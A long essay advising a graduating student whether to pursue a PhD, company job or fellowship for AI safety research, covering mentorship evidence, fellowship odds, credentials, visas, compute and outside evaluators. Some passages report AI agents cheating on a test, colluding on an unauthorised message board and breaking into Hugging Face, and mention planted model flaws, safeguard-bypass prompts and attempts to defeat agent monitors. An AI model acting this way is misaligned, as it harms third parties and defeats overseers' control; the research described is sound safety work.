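*Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) uses the Nazi expulsion of professors from German universities to study how professors affect their doctoral students. In 1933 the government began to dismiss Jewish and politically unwelcome scholars. Some mathematics departments lost several of their best professors, while others lost nobody. Doctoral students had not caused these losses, so Waldinger could compare students in both kinds of department before and after the expulsions. This avoids a problem with ordinary comparisons, where the best students usually go to the best professors.

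He found that when the quality of a department's professors was one standard deviation higher, a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal rose by 13 percentage points. The chance of becoming a full professor rose by 10 points, and the chance of ever being cited by other researchers rose by 16. This supports Gleave's claim that it matters enormously where a student does a PhD.

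The study has limits as evidence for this choice. It covers mathematicians in the 1920s and 1930s, who needed no computing clusters and had few options for similar work outside universities. The expulsions also disrupted departments in other ways, and those effects are hard to separate completely from the loss of good teachers. And Waldinger measured the quality of the professors, so his results don't show whether students benefited from weekly meetings, lectures or the professors' contacts.

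In *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020) compared students of mentors who would later win a scientific prize with students of mentors who had similar records but never won one. Their data covered nearly 40,000 scientists in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics, who had published more than a million papers between 1960 and 2017. The future prizewinners' students trained before the prize, so they couldn't simply have benefited from a prizewinner's name at the time.

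The students of future prizewinners were two to four times as likely as the matched students to win prizes themselves, enter the US National Academy of Sciences, or become exceptionally successful by other measures. They did best when they worked on original topics and wrote only a small share of their papers with their mentor. That is closer to Gleave's picture of a mentor who helps the student judge her own ideas than to a job in which she carries out the mentor's ideas.

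This is weaker evidence of causation than Waldinger's, because future prizewinners may have chosen more original students in ways that the matching did not account for. Major prizes are also rare, so a student's chance of winning one may still be small after a fourfold increase. A student who wants to prevent an AI disaster in the next few years may not need the kind of originality that wins prizes.

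Both studies support the value of a good mentor, but neither compared university training with training in a company or fellowship. They are therefore not evidence for choosing a weak adviser at a university over an excellent researcher at a company.

### The four routes side by side

Most of the figures in this comparison are impressions from people who have taken these routes, because nobody in the debate offered measurements of mentoring time.

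| Route | Mentor's time | Length | Who chooses the topic | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhD | Often one supervisor meeting a week, with help from postdocs and other students | About 3 to 7 years | The student, within limits that the adviser and the grant set | Potentially strong on ideas, slower on daily work; weak on relevance to safety in many departments |
| Company | Usually more frequent contact with a manager and team | Open | Often management | Strong on engineering; depends on the team for the employee's own ideas |
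| Nonprofit | Usually more frequent contact with a manager and team | Open | Often fixed by the existing agenda | Close to safety questions, but senior mentors may be scarce |
| Fellowship | Often weekly; half an hour is one commenter's figure | A few months to about a year | Usually within the mentor's area | An experienced safety researcher, for a short time |

A fellow who gets half an hour a week with a mentor meets Gleave's minimum of an hour every other week, but fellowships are short. The total is about 6 hours over three months, or about 22 over a year of 45 working weeks. A doctoral student who sees her adviser for an hour a week gets about 225 hours in five years. Even if half of those meetings are cancelled or wasted, she gets far more time with a mentor than the fellow does.

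One participant in the discussion thought that MATS mentors would often be happy to keep mentoring after the programme, but knew of no figures. Another replied that developing good research taste probably takes years of mentoring. If so, a fellowship can show a student how an experienced researcher thinks and help her decide whether she wants more mentoring, but it can't replace those years.

An hour a week with a senior researcher at a job would add up to 225 hours over five years, the same as in a PhD, and she would be paid much more. She would get the training that Gleave describes, without the degree, if she could propose a project of her own, hear why it is weak, and sometimes run it anyway. Meetings about deadlines and bugs in a project that her manager chose would make her a better engineer but would not give her that training.

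Before accepting a PhD place, a job or a fellowship, the student can ask the same questions. Who will discuss her ideas with her, how often, and how good are that person's own ideas? When did a junior person there last choose a project? Gleave points out that the best option on one route can be much better than a typical option on another. He thinks an engineering job at a top safety nonprofit is probably better than a PhD at a low-ranked university where nobody works on safety.

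### Whether there are enough advisers

Gleave thinks there are enough good and honest advisers for a student to find one, though a student who also wants an adviser interested in AI safety may have fewer to choose from. A commenter under his post said that many academics willing to supervise students interested in AI safety are leaving for industry because of salaries, access to computing power and the increasingly corporate character of universities. The commenter worried about how many PhD students the field could train this decade.

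This is one person's observation, with no count of how many professors have left, taken temporary leave, or newly become interested in safety. But the reasons are plausible, and recent cuts in American research grants have probably made universities less attractive. Another participant was willing to bet that companies would train many more alignment researchers than universities.

If professors do move to companies, the case for the PhD becomes weaker, because students have fewer advisers to choose from and some of the best mentors are now at companies, where a new employee might work with them. But a researcher who spent an hour a week with each doctoral student may not do the same for junior engineers once a product is due.

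An adviser may also leave after a student enrols. If she starts in 2027, she may depend on the same adviser until 2032 or 2033, and if that adviser leaves in her second year, her new supervisor may have no interest in her topic. In the spring, she can ask each possible adviser whether they expect to take leave or work part-time for a company, and who would supervise her if they did. A department with two or more professors interested in safety is a better choice than a department with one, even if that one is slightly more famous.

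## Which positions can a beginner get, and which require a doctorate?

Most AI safety employers don't require a doctorate, but they have many more applicants than places. The student graduating in May 2027 will probably find it easier to meet the formal requirements for a safety job than to get one. Her most likely way in is a fellowship, and fellowships publish more about their applicants and alumni than employers do.

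### Fellowships open to beginners

MATS places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort, and has run three cohorts a year since 2026. The next cohort lasts 12 weeks, from 19 January to 10 April 2027, in Berkeley and London. MATS pays a stipend of $19,200 and covers housing, food, travel and computing. Fellows can then apply for a paid extension of 6 to 12 months at $7,680 a month, and MATS reports that more than 80 per cent of those who apply get one. The longest extension would bring a fellow's funded research to about 15 months.

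The Anthropic Fellows Program lasts four months. Anthropic's researchers propose projects, and each fellow chooses one and shapes it with a mentor. Anthropic says more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025. For the cohorts that began in May and July 2026, it offered $3,850 a week, or about $65,000 in total. Fellows mostly work with public models rather than the company's internal systems.

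Constellation, which runs a research centre in Berkeley, offers the five-month *Astra Fellowship*. Fellows receive a stipend of $8,400 a month, and those in the empirical stream also get about $15,000 a month for computing. OpenAI started a pilot fellowship in September 2026 that ends in February 2027. It provides a stipend and mentors but no access to the company's internal systems (OpenAI, 2026).

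London has shorter programmes. LASR Labs pays £15,000 for 13 weeks from January 2027, and Pivotal Research paid £6,000 to £8,000 for about nine weeks in early 2026.

| Programme | Length | Pay | Places | Alumni outcome it reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 12 weeks, with a possible 6 to 12 more months | $19,200, plus housing and food | About 120 per cohort | 75 per cent of pre-2026 alumni work in AI safety or security |
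| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | $3,850 a week in mid-2026 | More than 200 since early 2025 | Over 35 per cent joined Anthropic to work on safety |
| Constellation's Astra | 5 months | $8,400 a month | Not stated | Over 80 per cent of the first cohort work full-time in AI safety |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | About 5 months | Monthly stipend | Not stated | First cohort still under way |
| LASR Labs | 13 weeks | £15,000, plus food | Not stated | 90 per cent went on to work in AI safety or security |
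| Pivotal Research | About 9 weeks | £6,000 to £8,000, plus meals | Not stated | Names employers, without a percentage |

The student has missed the January cohorts, but they would have clashed with her last term. Anthropic takes applications continuously, and in the last cycle the deadline for the May and July cohorts was 12 January. If the 2027 deadline is similar, she could apply within weeks of submitting her doctoral applications.

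The other application schedules suit her less well. In 2026, MATS closed applications for its autumn cohort on 7 June, and OpenAI planned to notify successful applicants by 25 July. If both keep to those dates, she will have to answer any university offer by 15 April, before she knows whether either would take her.

### The odds at MATS

MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, an unsigned analysis of the programme's application records, shows that 126 of the 2,203 applicants for the summer 2026 cohort received offers, or 5.7 per cent. A language model first screened out people who clearly fell below a minimum standard, and about 90 per cent passed. Models then scored the remaining applications, and 804 people reached the mentors. The mentors ranked 189 of them, and MATS put 63 of those on a waiting list.

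Offer rates also differed by research area. About 6.4 per cent of those who applied for empirical research got an offer, compared with 3.8 per cent in policy and strategy and 2.2 per cent in compute infrastructure. Applicants could choose several areas, so these groups overlap.

One person's chance of an offer can be very different from the average rate. Applicants who reached the mentors had about a 16 per cent chance, because the weaker applications had already been screened out. A student with a published paper and a strong reference probably has a chance well above the average, and someone who has never trained a model probably has one below it.

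For empirical research, MATS based half of an applicant's score on research skills, 35 per cent on technical skills and 15 per cent on soft skills such as communication. It then reduced the research part if the applicant's experience was far from the mentors' topics. Someone who scored 8 out of 10 on everything kept the 8 if her research was directly relevant, but if it was distant, MATS multiplied her research score by 0.6 and her total fell to 6.4. Several years of a doctorate in computer graphics would therefore have helped her less than the same years spent on language models.

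She would also compete against people with more education. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports that in the cohort before summer 2026, 28 per cent of applicants were at doctoral level and 36 per cent at master's level. The doctoral share appears to drop to 8 per cent in summer 2026, but the categories for that cohort add up to only 75 per cent, so missing records may explain most of the fall. The number of applicants did grow, from 1,296 to 2,210, counting duplicates.

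A rejection from MATS is weak evidence about whether someone could do good research. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compared fellows' applications with the ratings their mentors later gave them. The information in the applications, including level of education, explained 8 per cent of the variation in ratings in one cohort, 34 per cent in the next and 26 per cent in the one after. Each calculation used 55 to 67 fellows, and no single feature was a strong predictor in all three cohorts. MATS (2026) also reports that a standard coding test predicted who got in but not how well mentors rated them afterwards.

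Mentors only rated people who had already passed the selection, so the coding test might still separate strong applicants from weak ones in the full pool, just as height may matter little among professional basketball players but a lot for becoming one. Still, the choice among good applicants seems to involve a fair amount of luck.

That is a reason to apply more than once. MATS says it doesn't count earlier rejections against applicants and routinely accepts people after several attempts. If each attempt had an independent 5.7 per cent chance, three would give about a 16 per cent chance of getting in. But the attempts aren't independent, because an applicant who lacks a relevant project in the spring will probably still lack one in the summer. People who reapplied did better than first-time applicants, mostly by passing the early stages more often, but it isn't clear from the data how much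 of this was because they had improved and how much was because weaker applicants had given up.

### What the alumni figures measure

A reader should discount the table's figures of 75 and 90 per cent when estimating her own chance of getting a safety job after a fellowship. The programmes often can't trace everyone, and they chose people who were likely to succeed anyway.

In 2024, MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes. Of the 72 who replied, 49 per cent were working or interning on alignment or control (limiting the damage a misaligned AI could do), and another 29 per cent were doing alignment research independently. The combined 78 per cent includes people living on grants with no employer, who are in a very different position from those with permanent jobs.

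The 72 respondents were also only 46 per cent of the alumni. The share of all alumni working on alignment would be about 36 per cent if none of the non-respondents were doing so, and about 90 per cent if all of them were. The real figure is probably between these extremes, but alumni who found alignment work are more likely to answer a survey from a programme that helped them.

A later survey, in the third quarter of 2025, has the same problem and some new ones. MATS got 123 replies, mostly from recent cohorts. According to the analysis, successful alumni were more likely to respond, and the results are an upper limit on what MATS achieves. The categories must also overlap, because 94 per cent of the replies from one cohort came from people at AI safety organisations and 100 per cent from people at leading AI companies. The summary lists contacts and a stronger CV as what helped most, but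 the table puts improved research or technical skill first, with 32 mentions against 30 for the CV and 24 for contacts.

The 75 per cent figure that MATS now advertises covers everyone who finished the programme before 2026, which is a better group to count than survey volunteers. MATS doesn't explain in its announcement how it traced them or what it counted as "AI safety/security".

Anthropic's figure is easier to trust, since the company knows whom it has hired, but it has changed. Early in 2026 Anthropic reported that over 40 per cent of previous fellows had received a full-time offer and over 80 per cent had produced papers. Later that year it reported that over 35 per cent had joined the company and over 65 per cent had published. The programme has not necessarily become less successful, because some fellows may have turned down offers and others may still have been working on papers.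 However, it has grown quickly, and success rates often fall when a small programme expands.

The same caution applies to Astra, whose figure covers only the first cohort. LASR Labs counts people who "have gone on to work" in the field, which could include some who have since left it.

Selection is the bigger problem. Experienced researchers pick MATS fellows from a large field, and many of those fellows would have found safety jobs without the programme. If 75 out of 100 fellows later work in safety, and 50 of them would have done so anyway, the programme changed the careers of 25 people. Crediting it with all 75 would triple its apparent effect.

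MATS could measure this better by following the 63 people on its summer 2026 waiting list. Mentors wanted to work with them, so they resemble the people who got offers much more than the other rejected applicants do. If 70 per cent of the waitlisted people who never got a place worked in safety two years later, compared with 75 per cent of the fellows, the fellowship would have made little difference to who entered the field. If only 30 per cent did, the difference would have been large. The comparison would still favour the fellows somewhat, because mentors ranked them higher.

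Aryan Bhatt, an Astra fellow, worked with Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, then joined Redwood and now runs a team there. Michael Chen worked with METR during Astra and joined its policy team immediately afterwards. Constellation chose these stories for its own website, so they show that such moves are possible but not how often they happen.

### Competing for a job or a doctoral place

Employers rarely publish how many people apply for each safety job, so there is less evidence on hiring. 80,000 Hours calls these roles very hard to get, and even a selective fellowship doesn't guarantee one. In the 2024 MATS survey, 54 per cent of respondents had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews, and 64 per cent of those who gave further details had accepted an offer. About two-thirds of Anthropic's fellows did not join the company, though it says it has helped many of them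 into safety work elsewhere.

Machine learning doctorates are competitive too. 80,000 Hours suggests applicants will probably need something like a first-author workshop paper, a third-author paper at a major conference, and references from machine learning academics. Workshops are smaller meetings attached to conferences, and their papers are usually easier to publish. The student in the example has helped with one paper, so she may have roughly half that record. The guidance is a few years old, and the standard may have risen since.

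Wehner thinks that a place in a middle- or upper-ranking doctoral programme is often easier to get than a job at a safety organisation or leading AI company. He knows the field well but gives no admission rates, and he compares many universities with a small group of employers. A student who wants to work only with one of a few safety-minded advisers at famous departments might find a doctoral place just as hard to get.

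Recent cuts in federal grants have probably made it harder to get into a doctoral program. The fall in new doctoral students since 2021 doesn't necessarily mean worse odds, though, since fewer people may have applied, particularly from abroad. An American applicant could face less foreign competition for fewer places. The effect also varies by adviser, because one professor may have lost a grant while another has several years of private funding. Applicants can ask about an adviser's funding before accepting an offer.

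*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, despite its title, also gives a reason to choose a doctorate over a job at a safety organisation when a beginner has similar odds of getting either. If the organisation doesn't hire her, it will hire someone else who wants to work on safety. If she takes a doctoral place, the person she displaces may have had no interest in safety, in which case the field gains a researcher.

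The argument is sound, but it assumes that the organisation's next candidate is nearly as good as she is. The MATS numbers give this assumption some support. Mentors ranked 50% more people than the programme made offers to, so some acceptable people received no offer. She may add little in a junior job with many similar applicants, but if a job needs an unusual combination of skills, the employer might have left it empty without her. The argument also assumes that she will work on safety during the doctorate, which depends on the adviser.

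### Formal requirements and real ones

Anthropic requires full-time staff to have at least a bachelor's degree in a related field or equivalent experience. It says its fellows need no PhD, previous machine learning experience or published papers. OpenAI says it values research ability, technical judgement and execution over particular credentials when choosing fellows. Google DeepMind has traditionally expected Research Scientists to have a doctorate or equivalent research experience, but has been less strict with Research Engineers.

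| Position | Usual formal requirement | Place of a doctorate |
|---|---|---|
| MATS fellow | Evidence of reasoning and research potential | Not required |
| Anthropic fellow | Strong technical background and fluent Python | Not required |
| OpenAI safety fellow | Research ability, judgement and references | Not required |
| Anthropic full-time staff | Bachelor's degree or equivalent experience | Not required |
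| Google DeepMind Research Scientist | Doctorate or equivalent research experience | One way to meet the requirement |
| Specialist on an EU contract, top category | Three-year degree and a year's experience | Not required |
| American civil servant on the general pay scale | Degree or experience, depending on the grade | Qualifies for a higher starting grade |
| University professor | Doctorate | Required in nearly all cases |

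People without doctorates may rarely get a job even when they meet its formal requirements. An employer that accepts equivalent experience may still interview mostly people with doctorates, since their papers make them easy to judge. A bachelor's graduate with no papers meets Anthropic's minimum for staff but would be a weak candidate for most of its research jobs.

80,000 Hours says that some research lead roles will require a PhD, although it also thinks that large companies are blurring the line between leads and contributors. Wehner thinks the degree could help a person rise higher in some organisations, and Gleave's impression is that most leads at AI companies have doctorates.

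The number of research leads with doctorates is weak evidence that a doctorate helps people become leads. Suppose 70 of a company's 100 research leads have doctorates, as do 700 of its 1,000 researchers. Then 10 per cent of the researchers with doctorates became leads, and so did 10 per cent of those without. The degree would have made no visible difference to promotion, although it might have helped people get hired. A more useful figure is the share of people on each route who became leads, counting those who never joined the company.

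In MATS's analysis, education did not reliably predict how mentors rated fellows across cohorts, and neither did the other factors tested. Fellows with little formal education had already shown enough ability by other means to get in. This small piece of evidence suggests that a doctorate adds little information once a selector has good evidence of someone's work, but it doesn't show how a student can produce that evidence without one.

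A finished project and a reference from someone the employer trusts are probably the most useful evidence an applicant straight from a bachelor's degree can offer. MATS found that references from AI safety organisations were more closely associated with selection than any other type of reference. This favours people who already know the field, and it makes a short research job or an informal project with a safety researcher more valuable than its length suggests.

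### Universities and governments

A student who wants to become a professor should do a doctorate, because exceptions are too rare to plan around. The degree therefore also makes it possible to supervise doctoral students and run a university research group, and no fellowship leads directly to either role.

A doctorate is helpful in government and policy work but isn't necessary. Wehner thinks it gives people more credibility in governance, which is plausible because an official who can't judge a technical argument may judge the adviser's qualifications instead. Technical staff who test models depend on the degree less because they can show what they have built.

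On the US government's general pay scale, a new graduate with a bachelor's degree usually starts at grade 5 or 7, while someone with a doctorate qualifies for grade 11, or grade 12 in research positions. Applicants can often reach the same grades through experience, so someone who takes a job in 2027 may have caught up by the time she would have finished a doctorate. Agencies can also use other pay systems, and most federal jobs are open only to citizens.

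The European Union hires many specialists as contract staff, for whom the requirements are lower. The top category requires a university degree of at least three years and one year of relevant experience, which an applicant without a doctorate can have by 2028. Applicants normally have to be citizens of a member state.

Fellowship alumni have taken jobs at several of these bodies. Constellation lists the UK AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing centre, among the employers of Astra's first cohort. LASR Labs lists the UK institute and the EU AI Office as employers of its alumni. Some of those people may have had doctorates already, so the lists show only that a fellowship can be part of the route to these jobs.

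### Immigration

Work permission rules may limit a foreign student's options more than any degree requirement. Anthropic sponsors visas for full-time staff when it can, but not for fellows. Fellows must already have permission to work full-time in the United States, Britain or Canada, and must live in that country during the programme. A student on an American visa might get that permission through Optional Practical Training, if the government keeps the scheme affordable. MATS pays for J-1 exchange visitor visas, and Constellation helps foreign applicants with the visa process.

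Some J-1 visa holders, depending on their country and on who paid for the exchange, must spend two years at home before they can get certain work visas or permanent residence. Someone hoping to move straight from a fellowship to an American safety team should ask whether this rule applies to them before accepting the fellowship.

American companies often hire foreign graduates on the H-1B visa. Congress limits most employers to a combined 85,000 new visas a year and reserves 20,000 of those for people with a master's degree or doctorate from an American university. A master's degree therefore gives the same advantage as a doctorate, several years earlier. Universities and many nonprofit research organisations are exempt from the limit, which can make it easier for a foreign researcher to get a job there than at a company. The Trump administration has changed the fees and selection rules since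 2025, so anyone relying on this route needs to check the current rules.

The larger immigration benefit of a doctorate is the time it gives a student. Wehner mentions several years of stable employment as a reason for some foreigners to choose one. Publications from those years can also support an application for the O-1, a visa for people with extraordinary ability that does not require a degree. Someone who publishes as much at a company could apply for an O-1 too, but she would first need permission to work there.

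Britain's visa rules favour doctorates more directly. Under rules the government announced in 2025, people who apply for a Graduate visa from January 2027 can stay and work without an employer's sponsorship for 18 months after a bachelor's or master's degree, and for three years after a doctorate. A new PhD can therefore spend a year on a fellowship and still have two years to find a permanent job, while someone with a master's degree would have six months.

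## Is safety research more useful from a university or from inside an AI company?

If the student has offers from a good university adviser and a company's safety team, where her research could do more to make AI safe depends largely on what she wants to find out. Company researchers can work on the newest models, and their colleagues can act on the results. University researchers have much less computing power and no say over any product, but they can usually publish what they find. A few nonprofits also examine the companies' models as outsiders, and since October 2026 some of their staff have had desks inside the companies.

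### Computing power

Researchers train and run AI models on specialised chips called GPUs. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (2026) describes a 2024 survey in which the typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85 per cent had no budget for renting more from a cloud service. Companies produced nearly 90 per cent of the notable AI models of 2024, and the research group Epoch AI found none from a university. The computing used to train notable models has doubled about every five months. If that continued through a five-year doctorate, the largest training runs would become about 4,000 times bigger. It probably won't continue for that long, but half as many doublings would make them 64 times bigger.

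Four GPUs are enough for a lot of research, though. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 5,889 papers that eight leading conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024. All were about foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. The median paper used four GPUs, the same number the typical academic had. About three-quarters of all the papers collected had a senior author at a university. Only papers about pre-training, the expensive first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, used significantly more GPUs than the others.

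The true median is probably higher than four GPUs. Only about 17 per cent of the papers stated a number, and Hao and colleagues checked 140 papers with their authors and found that 46 per cent had used more GPUs than reported. Demand is also rising. According to *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026), half of the language-processing papers that gave a number in 2020 used one or two GPUs, but only 36 per cent did in 2025. Researchers with four GPUs also choose questions that four GPUs can answer, so their papers can't show how much safety work they had to leave out.

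A commenter on *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* called the shortage of computing power a "medium-sized deal", and had regularly thought of experiments and then not run them. Academics can often show that an idea works on a model with about 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). At two bytes each, these take up 14 gigabytes, which fits easily on one good research GPU. Somebody with more computing power then has to like the result enough to try the idea on a large model.

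Much safety research doesn't need a large model, and theory needs hardly any computing. A student can study the internals of an open-weight model, one whose parameters anybody can download. She can write a benchmark (a standard set of test questions), pay a small fee to run it on commercial chatbots, and look for prompts that get past their safeguards. She can also train a small model with a deliberate flaw, such as giving bad advice whenever a prompt mentions a certain year, and test whether an inspection method finds it. This has an advantage over studying a company's real model, because she knows what the method should find.

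Universities also differ a lot in computing power. *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) found an average of 355 GPUs per 1,000 active users at eight institutions, and many of those users probably work in other sciences. In the United States, about 71 per cent of the people who used national research computers from 2014 to 2023 came from the universities with the most research activity. A student with offers from two departments could easily have several times more computing power at one than at the other.

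### Unreleased models and training records

For safety researchers at universities, lack of access to companies' unreleased models is probably a larger obstacle than lack of computing power, which a grant can cover. The Indian Express reports that the models behind Anthropic's recent acceleration were unreleased. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October 2026. In informal polls and interviews, staff who used the most capable one said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That figure may be far too high, but no academic could examine the model to check.

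The same problem applies to dangerous behaviour. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a test. METR and Redwood Research later analysed more than 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning. They found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack (The Indian Express, 2026). An academic could have built a small imitation of this incident, but only OpenAI and the people it invited could study the real one.

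Some questions also require a record of how a company trained its model. To find out why a model deceives people, a researcher would want its training data, its test results, and checkpoints, which are copies saved at different stages of training. Checkpoints would let her see when the deception began and look for what had changed just before, which she could only guess at from the finished model.

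Working at a company doesn't guarantee access to its internal systems or enough computing power. Fellows at Anthropic and OpenAI work mostly without the internal systems, so they can face nearly the same limits as doctoral students. Safety staff also compete with product teams for GPUs. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's alignment work, said when he resigned in May 2024 that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power.

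### Getting a method into use

Wehner's strongest argument against the university is that most papers change nothing outside academia, because they deal with problems that don't matter in practice, fail to reach the right person, or reach people who ignore them. Company staff hear about safety problems as they arise, know what evidence would persuade the people in charge, and can build the solution into the product. Wehner exempts fundamental research, which may only be useful years later as part of somebody else's breakthrough.

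He offers no count of papers, and nobody seems to have counted how many safety projects inside companies come to nothing either. Some indirect evidence supports him. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) found that company researchers favor company papers in their citations, more strongly than academics favor academic papers. But engineers can use a method without citing it, and companies may cite each other simply because they work on similar large models. Still, an academic who hopes a company will notice her paper should probably do more than publish it.

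Some academic methods reach companies quickly. To train a chatbot to give answers that people prefer, developers used to train a second model to score the answers, then train the chatbot to earn high scores. In May 2023, researchers at Stanford University published direct preference optimisation, which skips the second model and trains the chatbot on pairs of better and worse answers. They tested it on models with up to about 6 billion parameters, well within a university's means. Eleven months later, Meta announced that it had used the method, among others, to train Llama 3.

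Linear probes took much longer to get from research into a product. A probe is a simple program that uses a model's internal activity to predict something, such as whether a user is asking for help with a weapon. Researchers in Montreal described probes in 2016 as a way to understand what a network's layers had learned. In January 2026, Google DeepMind reported that its research on probes had informed the ones it uses in Gemini to detect misuse. For most of that decade there were no chatbots like Gemini to protect, so a useful safety method could spread much faster now.

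These successes are consistent with Wehner's claim that they are rare. Direct preference optimisation also saved developers work, so they had a reason to adopt it even if they didn't care about safety. Outside researchers would find it harder to get companies to adopt a method that makes a chatbot slower or more expensive. An employee could at least argue for it in the meeting where managers decide.

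One advantage of an academic method is that every developer can use it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fix developed inside a company has a 30 per cent chance of being used there, while a method published from a university has a 3 per cent chance of being used at each of five big developers. On average, 0.3 developers would use the company's fix and 0.15 would use the university's method. The two would be equal if the method's chance at each developer rose to 6 per cent. Company researchers also publish, which increases the expected use of their work, but some of their results stay secret.

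Academic projects can be short, too. In Hao and colleagues' survey, the median project took 123 days. If the student in the example began a project of that length in the spring of 2028, a company could be using the result by 2029, as long as she chose a problem the company wanted to solve.

### Choosing a topic and publishing the results

*You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* argues that a doctorate gives researchers much more freedom to pursue their own ideas than a job does, and that this freedom is often nearly complete. It matters most to people who think the existing safety teams are working on the wrong things, because those teams are unlikely to hire a beginner to show that their plans are mistaken.

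Professors and grants take away some of that freedom. Wehner points out that academics need prestigious publications to win grants and must persuade grant committees that their topics are worth funding, so researchers crowd into fashionable areas. An unpopular question about AI risk may be as hard to fund at a university as at a company. Companies also pay for a good deal of academic research. Among the papers for which Hao and colleagues could identify the type of funder, 86 per cent had government money and 29 per cent had corporate money; some had both.

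Academics normally decide when to publish, whereas companies review papers first. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had tightened its review and introduced a six-month embargo on generative AI papers it considered strategic. Such rules can protect a company's commercial advantage, but they can also have a safety purpose, because a paper that explains how to make models better may speed up every developer. According to ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic gave both reasons for censoring METR's report on the company's progress, as he thought the missing details were commercially sensitive and would have shown others how to go faster.

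Safety researchers can't always avoid company secrets by staying away from capabilities work. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can read it for signs that a model is planning something harmful. Some new designs could make models more capable but harder to understand. Whether a company plans to use such a design is one of the most important things a safety researcher could tell the public, and one of those the company most wants to hide.

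### Speaking in public

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that the company suspected them of telling an outside safety researcher about the internal designs of its models. A week before the firings, its security team asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages.

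Outsiders cannot check either side's account. OpenAI said it fired the three for breaking clear policies on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni says he never shared the company's intellectual property and calls the stated reason a pretext. Korbak said that talking to METR had been part of his job, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The three also warned that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak.

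All three had criticised the industry in public while they worked there. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi recalls that Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so. Wang was one of almost 1,400 people who signed a petition asking the US government to control the pace of AI development. She guessed that the signatories made up 8 to 10 per cent of the leading companies' employees. So even by the researchers' own account, OpenAI had tolerated a lot of public criticism before it fired them.

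An employee can therefore probably say publicly that she thinks AI is dangerous, but she takes a serious risk if she shows an outsider the evidence without permission. The rules may also still apply after she leaves. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned.

A doctoral student who has never seen a company's confidential data can speak freely about that company. She may hesitate to criticise her adviser, whose reference she needs, or a company that funds her lab, but her university is unlikely to expel her for talking to METR.

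### Working as an outside evaluator

Josh Engels left Google DeepMind's safety team in August 2026 to join METR. He had enjoyed the work and had offers from Anthropic and OpenAI, but he thought there was a "terrifying chance" that AI would cause immense harm within five years. The Indian Express reports that he plans to study where misalignment comes from in training, whether current safeguards are good enough, and whether researchers are on track to solve alignment. Company researchers also study the first two questions, but the third is awkward for them to study if their employer needs the answer to be yes.

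Engels will depend on companies for access, and until recently they gave outsiders very little. That changed in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company has begun to give a METR team access like an employee's. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, but not to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can insist on narrow redactions, and METR can object to these in public without revealing what they cover.

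Other evaluators have weaker rights. Anthropic gives SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, a lower level of access, under which evaluators need the company's approval to publish. On 16 November, OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will place six people inside the company for four months to assess whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. OpenAI may remove confidential evidence from Apollo's reports, but not because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the access Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

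METR has used its independence to disagree with a company that gave it data. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a staff survey that METR thought was too small and too vague to show much about the level of risk. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted the company's judgement that the risk of catastrophe from its models in mid-July had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An employee could have reached the same conclusions but would have needed the company's permission to publish them.

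Outsiders have also found practical faults. METR's list of updates includes two three-week attempts to defeat the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their AI agents, the second with a colleague from Redwood Research. Both turned up new vulnerabilities. This work resembles that of a company's security team, and it avoids Wehner's worry about research that nobody uses, because the company has asked for the result.

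The main weakness is that the companies choose their evaluators and can stop inviting them. Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR. OpenAI instead signed a new agreement in November, but no law required it to. Money can also compromise an evaluator. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for assessing risks, though AI companies give it free use of their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic directly pays another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, and the two run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes an open letter in which evaluators argued against this sort of commercial tie.

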